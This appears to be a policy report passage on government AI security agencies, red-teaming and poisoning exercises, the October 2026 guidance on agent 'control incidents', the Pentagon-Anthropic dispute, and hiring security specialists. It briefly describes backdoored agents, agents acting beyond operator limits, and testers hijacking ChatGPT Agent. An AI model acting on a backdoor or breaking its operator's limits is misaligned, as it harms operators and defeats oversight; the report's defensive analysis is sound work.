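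A government could also threaten to punish sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. In the inequality, this commitment raises *R*, while better security lowers *p*. The commitment would discourage ordinary theft and sabotage, where the attacker's gain is limited, but fear of sanctions would be unlikely to stop a state that believed its survival was at stake.

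## Security agencies in AI risk work

A government that threatens to punish sabotage has to find out who did it, which is largely a job for intelligence agencies. By late 2026, American and British agencies were also testing AI models and advising their developers, nearly always by agreement and without powers to compel anyone. Several of the American bodies had new names. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one under the Marine Corps' guidance, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

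### Who does what

| Body | Legal basis | What it can do | Concrete output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Test models that developers choose to submit, and write voluntary guidance | Ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, October 2026 |
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | The NSA's general security powers | Advise private developers | Co-author of the ten practices |
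| UK AI Security Institute | Part of Britain's science and technology department | Test models that developers choose to submit, and publish research | The 250-document experiment, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute |
| Super Intelligence Force | President Trump's announcement of 4 October 2026 | Coordinate other agencies | A report due around 1 February 2027 |
| Justice Department task force | A departmental memorandum of 13 October 2026 | Coordinate investigations, prosecutions and civil cases | Planned guidance on prosecuting AI-related crime |

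CAISSI is evidently the new name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It cannot demand a model or block a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it tiny and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of the same Associated Press story. In April, the government dismissed one director within days of hiring them, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

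In November 2024 the centre's predecessor formed a group called TRAINS to test models for national-security risks. Its members included the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The group gave a small civilian office access to people with security clearances and specialist knowledge, but the agencies have made little of its work public.

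Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary testing run by the NSA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI said it supported federal testing, possibly through the Commerce Department's centre. The NSA knows more about how states attack, but a civilian centre can publish its findings more easily.

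The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. The agency can impose security rules on the government's military and classified systems, but it can only advise private AI developers. It keeps its staff numbers secret.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, because it has no statutory powers. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its links to British intelligence go back to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

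Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The other members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump described it as a coordinating body, so any power to compel a company would have to come from its members' own agencies.

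The Justice Department's task force has more direct access to such powers. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges in an AI case. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group.

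### The October practices and their gap

CAISSI, the NSA's centre and CISA published ten practices on 16 October for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the main new concept, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set.

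The agencies treat an action as instructed if the instruction came from the operator or from "any adversarial source". A backdoored agent that did what its attacker had trained it to do would therefore not count as a control incident. This sensibly separates sabotage from malfunction, but an operator who has just watched an agent send out confidential files may not know which it was. A developer that read the definition too literally might wait to report the event until it had found out.

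The agencies advise developers to keep the weights, checkpoints and tamper-resistant logs, including records of actions that the system blocked. They also recommend checking key facts with people and with models from outside the suspect model's family. An investigator could use this material to find out when a behaviour first appeared and what changed beforehand. Developers can then share the results with CAISSI and the NSA, though such reports are voluntary unless the law already requires them.

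### What agencies can offer

Secret intelligence is the most obvious thing that agencies have and companies lack. An AI developer sees attacks on its own network, while an intelligence service may be reading the attackers' messages. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported in October that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. The officials' evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot judge the conclusion, but a company would struggle to investigate such a suspicion on its own.

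Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, through which frontier developers and national-security agencies would exchange warnings. Banks have had a similar body since 1999. A warning is useful only if the people who run a developer's defences are allowed to read it, so the agencies would have to remove secret details or clear some of the developer's staff. They would also have to be willing to share, even though a warning that names an attacker's server may reveal how the agency found it.

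Agencies also employ experienced attackers. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises with two kinds of red team (authorised attackers). Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and private companies that specialise in machine-learning security would try to poison frontier models. This division suits each group's expertise, since intelligence agencies have more practice at intrusion than at designing training data.

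Exercises of this kind could measure how often a developer catches an attacker who is adapting to its defences, which published tests of backdoor detectors cannot. Measuring this well would take many attempts. A developer that caught 18 of 20 planted poisonings would have a detection rate of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 68 to 99 per cent. The teams would probably have to use smaller models or isolated copies of the training data, because nobody would want to poison a real frontier model repeatedly.

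Some testers outside intelligence agencies are also skilled at attacking AI systems. In 2025 testers at the Commerce Department's centre found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. They combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and took control of the computer it was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. Intelligence agencies are harder to replace when a test depends on techniques that only governments know.

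The nuclear weapons laboratories offer another kind of secret knowledge. A developer that wants its model to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons needs to know which questions are dangerous, and much of that information is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, on a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. In 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. Anthropic did not have to come under government control or learn how to build a nuclear weapon to take part.

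Governments have an advantage over companies in vetting staff, and they also have legal powers that companies lack. The FBI can obtain search warrants, and prosecutors can charge a thief. A company that broke into an attacker's server to recover stolen weights would probably be committing a crime, but an agency might be authorised to do it.

Besides the voluntary NIST standards, Banerjee and Aarne recommend three new programme managers at government research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA. One would fund work on detecting subverted models, another on securing AI infrastructure, and the third on "AI control", which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions even if nobody can be sure the model is sound. They argue that companies will not pay for enough of this research themselves, which is plausible because a detector that one developer paid for would also benefit its competitors.

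The government has its own reasons to fund the protection of AI systems from sabotage, because its agencies use them. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A backdoor in a widely used model could therefore affect the agencies responsible for investigating it.

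### Finding technical staff in an emergency

If a developer discovered a backdoor in a coding agent that thousands of organisations used, the government would need many people who understood how such models are trained. CAISSI could not supply them, because even if it spent its whole $10 million on staff, it could employ only 40 people at $250,000 each.

American law gives agencies some ways to bring in people quickly. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, state governments and federally funded research centres for two years, renewable for two more, but not from ordinary companies. An agency can also appoint outside experts as special government employees for up to 130 days a year. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, provided for a reserve of executives trained to take government jobs in a national emergency. A similar reserve of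 AI engineers would suit this problem better than recruiting them once an emergency has begun, though Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

Even with fast hiring, members of a reserve would need to get security clearances before an emergency, because a full clearance often takes many months. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in AI companies, and federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own investments. An engineer sent from one developer to investigate another would also learn a competitor's secrets. The government could prepare waivers and confidentiality agreements in advance, and use academics where a conflict was too serious. The head of the government's personnel office sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which should make these preparations easier.

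### Whether security thinking lowers safety standards

Some critics think that treating AI as a matter of national security makes it less safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, make this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They base it on risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone has to act. They describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop formal risk analysis for nuclear power. He proposed that a plant's risk should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in ordinary life.

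In Starr's view, experts should estimate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which ones the public would accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over both jobs. These organizations claim that the United States is in an arms race with China, which makes delay look more dangerous than a faulty system. They also use engineering terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely than engineers do, which makes a system seem to have passed stricter tests than it has. As a result, Khlaaf and Myers West argue, the military adopts unreliable AI, which gives China new weaknesses to exploit.

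Officials who judge an AI system by whether its benefits exceed its risks will tolerate more risk when they place more value on staying ahead. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is a reason to move quickly even if the technology's dangers have not changed.

But the history that Khlaaf and Myers West tell also counts against the stronger claim that rivalry makes low standards inevitable. They point out that Starr worked during a nuclear arms race and still wanted strict limits. More recently, fear of foreign spies led contributors to the SL5 draft to propose rules so strict that developers may resist them. Security specialists tend to raise standards for keeping attackers out. The danger is greater when the same officials decide whether a model is reliable enough to use, since a well-guarded system can still make fatal mistakes.

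### Secrecy

An agency that discovers a weakness in a model may have good reason to keep it secret until the developer has fixed it. But secrecy prevents other developers from learning from the discovery and outsiders from checking it. The September warning about distillation had this problem, because the agencies accused six companies without publishing the underlying records.

CAISSI's failure to publish is more worrying because publishing was part of its purpose. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on the safety of AI systems. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the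 technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected that independent checks grow weaker when laboratories police their own models.

Others told the news agency that working closely with the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. That may be true, since the centre has a tenth of the resources it needs, but influence over policy would not replace published results. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and a risk report that Trump had requested from his science advisers.

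Secret work can still have independent reviewers. Lawrence Livermore opened in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two laboratories check each other's assessments of the nuclear stockpile. An AI testing centre could have a second security-cleared team repeat its most important tests. Some intelligence research can also be public. The final report on IARPA's TrojAI programme, for example, describes where the backdoor detectors failed.

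Congress could provide another check. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. Committees can demand unpublished reports and read classified ones in private, but they can't easily judge the technical work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing the safety of agents that act in the real world.

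### Agencies that also attack

Another reason for developers to be cautious is that the NSA and GCHQ break into foreign systems as well as defending their own countries' systems. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used AI software has to choose between reporting it, so that everyone can fix it, and keeping it secret to use against a rival.

The NSA kept secret a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, until hackers obtained and published it in 2017. Others then used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which disrupted hospitals and companies around the world. Keeping a similar flaw secret in the software that runs AI models could leave American developers exposed too, since they use many of the same public programs as their Chinese competitors.

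NIST's 2006 approval of Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, is an even closer parallel to the present arrangement. Leaked documents suggested in 2013 that the NSA had deliberately given the method a weakness that would let the agency break encryption that relied on it. NIST told people to stop using Dual EC and later withdrew it. Foreign and American companies therefore both have some reason to check security advice from NIST and the NSA carefully.

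Defenders of the agencies reply that attackers make the best advisers on defence because they know which measures stop them. The American government also has a formal process for deciding which security flaws to disclose, and published its rules in 2017. GCHQ described its own process in 2018. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review, but the flaws it kept could include the most dangerous ones.

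The risk is smaller if the agency tests a developer's defences without keeping copies of the model or a permanent way in. A contract could require it to report every flaw it finds during the test. This would not stop the NSA from looking for similar flaws elsewhere, but the developer would be better protected than before.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

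In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The government more typically gives this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

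The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. Officials feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. As evidence, they cited an occasion when Claude would not answer researchers' questions at one agency, and another when Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the Constitution.

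Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public views? | Yes | No, the cause was its refusal of a contract term |
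| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

The California judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court ruled that FASCSA did not require a bad motive, and did not dispute that Anthropic lacked one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA did require one. The majority also decided that the Pentagon's failure to give the company the required notice had not affected the outcome (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

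FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or give it unwanted functions. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court still found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its models, and nearly all models refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to almost any supplier whose restrictions displeased the Pentagon.

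The Pentagon's worry is reasonable. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and a refusal learned in training is harder to predict than a clause in a contract. China has a similar worry about Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, which makes them very different from a backdoor. A buyer who finds a supplier's terms unacceptable can normally choose another product without declaring the supplier a security risk. Labeling Anthropic a security risk also let the Pentagon tell its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it.

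OpenAI's account of its Pentagon contracts makes the reason for the label less clear. In July the company said the contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted limits similar to those it rejected from Anthropic. The two companies' terms may differ in wording or in who decides whether a use is forbidden, and such a difference could matter a great deal during an operation.

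Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until a court or the Pentagon changes the FASCSA designation, contractors must remove Claude from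 Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The dispute has not ended all cooperation. In September, while the Pentagon still called Anthropic a risk, the NSA and FBI warned that Chinese firms had copied its models. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November two Democratic members of Congress requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and Clayton's office on whether advanced AI could break encryption.

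Developers still have a reason to hesitate before letting government red teams test their systems. Their reports would list a company's worst weaknesses, and a government in dispute with that company could cite them as proof that its products were unsafe. Michael, who confirmed in September that the Pentagon's label still applied, now sits on the group that coordinates federal AI policy. A written rule that agencies may use test results only to fix the flaws would reduce this risk, and the government would lose little by adopting it if it wants the tests to improve security.

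## The argument for recruiting security-trained people

AI developers and research groups can also hire people with security training, instead of relying on an agency's help. Since 2019 several writers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have urged security professionals to take such jobs. Their argument has four premises:

1. States will try to steal or sabotage the most advanced AI systems.
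2. Stopping them takes skills that few AI researchers have.
3. Few people with those skills work on AI risk.
4. Each additional recruit therefore makes a large difference.

### The texts behind the argument

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, where "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk. Both worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. They feared that a reckless thief might be the first to use a very powerful AI system. They also thought a developer that felt safe from theft would be more willing to spend time on safety tests.

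In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish of Anthropic's security team and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, followed this up with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which focused on why states would attack. By February 2024, Ladish had left Anthropic and thought that companies could not solve the problem alone. In a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he called for a partnership between developers and government.

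The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours now recommends AI security work to people who suit it. Its 2026 review, *AI security*, says that a security professional can learn enough about AI much more easily than an AI specialist can learn security.

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving narrowed the field to a shortlist of five neglected problems:

- protecting models from theft and tampering
- controlling who may use them
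- verifying what large computers are being used for
- getting useful work from AI systems that nobody fully trusts
- catching AI systems that run without permission

These texts come from a small group of connected people. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their idea with 80,000 Hours, Ladish and Heim presented their text as a sequel to Zabel and Muehlhauser's, and Chaver works for the grant-maker that employed Zabel and Muehlhauser, which has since been renamed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be.

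### States as attackers

Ladish and Heim gave three reasons to expect attacks by states. AI has military uses, it is commercially valuable, and governments may come to believe that it will decide which countries are strongest. Most of their evidence came from other industries. For example, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013.

The evidence about AI itself has improved since then. OpenAI has reported a Chinese group's attempts to break in, and Iran has bombed data centres. But nobody has publicly documented a top-priority state operation against a frontier model's weights. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected such thefts had already happened, but he gave no example. The known attacks justify hiring defenders, but the need for people who have worked against the very best attackers depends more on what states do next.

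### What security specialists do that others would not

Ladish and Heim write that engineers habitually ask how to make a system work, while security specialists ask how to make it fail. They imagine a developer who worries about a code-writing model and puts it in a Docker container, a common way to separate a program from the rest of the computer. A specialist would consider this insufficient, because the container shares the computer's operating system and a flaw there could let the model out.

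One of a specialist's first tasks is to work out who might attack, what they want and which route they would take. Ladish's example is the F-35, an American fighter aircraft whose designs China stole. The hackers broke into some of the project's less secure companies and used that access to reach others. If 30 suppliers each held part of a secret, and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of a break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in in any given year would be about 60 per cent (1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60), however much the developer spent on its own network.

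Counter-intelligence is the work of finding and misleading foreign spies. Chinese hackers once stole 22 million personnel records from the US government. The CIA kept its staff's records elsewhere, but some of its officers were posing as diplomats. According to Ladish, China could identify them because they were missing from files where real diplomats appeared, and the United States had to withdraw many of them. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by deleting the members of a secret project from its staff directory, because a spy with an older copy would know whom to approach.

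Specialists also run insider-risk programmes. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want one team to combine information from the security, personnel and legal departments, and to suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. In Linwei Ding's case, his uploads, his trips to China and an intern's use of his badge were each easy to overlook alone, but a team that saw them together would probably have investigated sooner.

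Such a programme needs experienced people partly because most of its alarms will be false. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are disloyal, and a check flags 80 per cent of disloyal employees and 2 per cent of honest ones. It would flag four disloyal people and about 100 honest ones. An experienced investigator would treat a flag as a reason to look further, whereas an inexperienced one might accuse innocent colleagues, which would lead others to hide their problems.

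Data centres also need people who understand industrial equipment. Most AI researchers have no experience with the controllers that run pumps, valves and power supplies. A specialist who knew how Stuxnet worked would ask whether an intruder could overheat a building while the operators' screens showed normal temperatures. One safeguard is a thermometer that does not report through the same controller.

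Finally, security specialists run red teams. Ladish thinks the best state hackers are much better than the best commercial testers. States also do things that testers legally cannot, such as planting spies or breaking into a supplier without its consent. A former intelligence officer could not do these things for a private company either, but would know how to imitate them. For example, a volunteer on the staff could play a recruited insider, and the team could see how long the company took to notice.

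These skills are less useful against corrupted training data. A security specialist can restrict who changes a dataset and record where each file came from, but recognising a subtle backdoor in a model is a machine-learning problem. Chaver's survey excludes work that relies heavily on machine-learning research. The second premise is therefore much stronger for theft, spies and physical attacks than for model subversion.

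### How scarce these people are

The available figures count different groups:

| Date | Group | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Security experts then in demand for work on catastrophic risks | About 3 to 15 | Zabel and Muehlhauser |
| 2022 | Anthropic's security team | Two, both part-time | Ladish |
| February 2024 | Anthropic's security team | A few dozen, due to double soon | Ladish |
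| Undated, probably late 2025 or later | People who had significantly advanced the five shortlisted problems | About 120 | Chaver |
| March 2026 | The SL5 Task Force's technical group | 100 | Thiergart and colleagues |

Chaver estimates that the 120 people she counted do the work of 40 to 60 full-time staff, so on average they spend a third to half of their time on these problems. Zabel and Muehlhauser had predicted that demand would more likely than not exceed 25 security experts within ten years, and thought demand for over 75 was plausible. Chaver's figure suggests the first forecast came true early, though she also counts people who are not security experts.

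Her total could be far off. She estimates that only 30 to 40 people do work such as implementing SL5, although the task force says its technical group alone has 100 members. She may have counted only major contributors, and she says she probably missed non-public research.

A small workforce is a shortage only if employers want to hire more people and cannot find them. None of the five texts gives the number of unfilled posts. The most direct evidence of a shortage is from Open Philanthropy, which began looking for a security expert in February 2018 and had not found one when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in 2019. They had the impression that talented candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere.

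They also attributed the failure to the unusual nature of the job, its low prestige in the security profession, and their own difficulty judging candidates. A reader replied that he had hired security consultants without exceptional difficulty, perhaps for $200 an hour or more. He was told that Open Philanthropy wanted someone who could plan against new threats, including targeted attacks by states. That suggests a shortage of senior people with an unusual mix of skills, not of security staff in general.

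Anthropic's security staff grew from two part-timers to a few dozen people in about two years, which shows that a rich developer can hire. 80,000 Hours says, without giving figures, that frontier companies pay a lot, non-profits can sometimes match ordinary security salaries, and governments pay less, so any shortage is probably worst in government. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) adds that even the US government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

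### How much one recruit adds

Zabel and Muehlhauser acknowledge that a recruit's value depends on who would otherwise have done the job. A company with many good applicants might have hired someone nearly as good, while an organisation that has searched for a year without finding anyone gains the recruit's whole contribution. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing for small research groups and government offices than for the largest developers.

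A few people can sometimes have a large effect. Chaver notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now cite RAND's report on model weights in their safety policies. She also credits IAPS with being the first to publicly promote location checks for chips, a feature Nvidia later built. But Nvidia was also under pressure from Washington over smuggling, so it is hard to say how much the researchers contributed.

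She thinks the larger gap is between proposing a defence and building it. Policy research groups are fairly well established, but few organisations outside the developers turn those groups' proposals into working technology. If she is right, another engineer who can build a prototype would probably help more than another person who writes recommendations.

Money also limits what recruits can achieve. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and he cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research could take five years. A specialist who finds a serious flaw still needs managers who will pay to fix it. OpenAI allegedly left a reported flaw unfixed for months, and if that is true, hiring more people to find flaws would not have solved the problem.

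### Combining specialists and engineers

The SL5 Task Force brings security specialists together with the engineers who would have to use their defences. Its executive group, which looks for obstacles and steers the work, includes national-security leaders and decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Its technical group has teams for machines, networks, software, suppliers and staff.

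Pairing a security specialist with an AI engineer lets each correct the other. Someone who has built secure rooms for an intelligence agency knows how signals escape through walls, but may not know what an AI researcher needs to do in a day. The engineer can point out which rules would stop the work altogether.

The task force planned to test its ideas in a prototype data centre in 2026, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a notice from the MATS research fellowship programme. The projects on offer included testing the building's physical security and measuring how an air gap affects researchers' productivity. Such measurements could help settle the disagreement among RAND's experts about which protections cost too much.

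The notice also indicates which skills the task force needs. Applicants must have a degree in computer science or electrical engineering, or comparable experience, and at least three years in security, infrastructure engineering or related work. Experience with shielded rooms and secure buildings is preferred but not required. Chaver likewise wants engineers from AI developers, large cloud companies or national-security work, and 80,000 Hours says demand is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. The argument therefore supports recruiting security engineers in general more strongly than recruiting former intelligence officers in particular.

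### If no defence can stop the best attackers

Recruiting defenders might achieve little if a leading state can always get in. A reader of Ladish and Heim's essay thought developers could keep out most attackers but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from at least stealing source code, because there were too many routes, including disloyal staff and compromised suppliers. The reader thought treaties or some form of deterrence would be necessary, and added that spying can sometimes calm a race, because a government that sees its rivals are far behind may be less tempted to cut corners on safety.

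The reply to that comment called the matter an open question and said success might be possible with enough resources. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, made the more modest claim that defenders could at least make attacks "a lot more expensive". That is reason enough to hire security-trained people, since even a top state has a limited number of elite hackers and will attack fewer targets if each one takes longer.

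Security specialists would also be useful if the pessimists were right. A treaty needs people who can check whether the other side is cheating, and that requires much the same knowledge of chips, networks and deception. Specialists could also tell a developer that it cannot protect a planned model, which might persuade the developer to delay training it.

### Security professionals who doubt the danger

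Many security professionals do not share their recruiters' worries about catastrophic risk from AI. Their employers mostly pay them to prevent ransomware, data leaks and regulatory breaches. Years of exaggerated advertising for AI security products have also made some sceptical of large claims about AI. They may regard catastrophic risk as science fiction, or agree that it matters but have no time to work on it.

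This disagreement does not matter for much of the work. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can still design an excellent insider-risk programme, because the company's secrets are worth protecting anyway. They may also notice weak arguments that believers have stopped questioning.

Security staff's beliefs about AI matter more in jobs that involve setting priorities. A security chief who sees AI as ordinary business software may spend the budget on common crimes and leave little for rare attacks by states. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people who already cared about catastrophic risk to concentrate more on state attackers. An organisation could therefore reserve the jobs that set priorities for people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and recruit widely for the rest.

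80,000 Hours says that most leaders in AI safety have little practical security experience and sometimes reinvent existing methods. AI safety groups could attract more security specialists by describing specific jobs, such as protecting a model's weights from a corrupt administrator, before asking anyone to accept a theory about superintelligence.

### Clearances, nationality and publication

People from national-security jobs often hold a security clearance that lets them read classified information. LawAI notes that only US citizens can get the clearances that much emergency AI work would require, which excludes many of the country's AI experts. The wait for a clearance is also long and may be growing. In March 2026 an industry representative on a federal advisory committee complained that decisions were taking longer, according to the National Archives' *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report*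 (2026).

Thiergart argued in her talk that government clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not American citizens. Her only figure was an informal guess that about 70 per cent of xAI's technical staff were East Asian. This is poor evidence for her point because it describes ethnicity rather than citizenship, and ethnicity would be a very bad basis for deciding whom to trust. She concluded, more sensibly, that the United States should welcome anyone who wanted to help and could pass a new kind of vetting.

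Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. After objections from the industry, they left the idea out of the June 2026 executive order. The ban would have shut out some possible spies, but also many of the people who build and secure the models. Ding's case does not show that nationality is a useful test, since it was his behaviour that should have alerted Google.

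A presidential memorandum that June offered a less drastic option. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models, including by helping them vet staff. Personnel security is also one of the five parts of Nevo's proposed national programme. Government help with vetting could make companies' own checks more reliable without requiring every employee to hold a clearance, although foreign citizens would still be hard to screen.

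Clearances also restrict what people can publish. Former employees of American intelligence agencies normally have to submit writing about their work for official review. A specialist might know from secret reports that a defence fails but be unable to tell colleagues why. This is a serious drawback in a young field that depends on shared research, though a smaller one if only a few people hold clearances and they pass on advice that does not reveal its source. 80,000 Hours considers a clearance helpful because it keeps some jobs open, but does not say everyone needs one.

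### Former officials at AI companies

The best-known former official at an AI company is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the NSA and commanded US Cyber Command. OpenAI appointed him to its board in June 2024 and said he would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. He had relevant experience, since the NSA announced its AI Security Center under his leadership, as SecurityWeek notes. But a board member oversees a company's security rather than running it. His name may also have reassured customers and officials, as the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) suggests.

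According to a Chinese-language book published online by yangbenwai, two former heads of cybersecurity at the NSA have also become advisers, Rob Joyce to OpenAI and his successor, Dave Luber, to Anthropic, where he joined an advisory council in August 2025. The book is a weak source, though Joyce also contributed to the SL5 draft. Broadband Breakfast reported in 2026 that Caroline Zier, who came from the Pentagon, leads OpenAI's work on limits to military use.

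According to OpenAI's job advertisement, its *Head of Government Cyber Integration* would advise on tests of its models with agencies such as the NSA, CISA and Cyber Command, and on programmes that give trusted defenders access to its tools. The person would also help the company take government missions into account in its decisions. This is mostly liaison work, so knowing how agencies operate is an obvious advantage.

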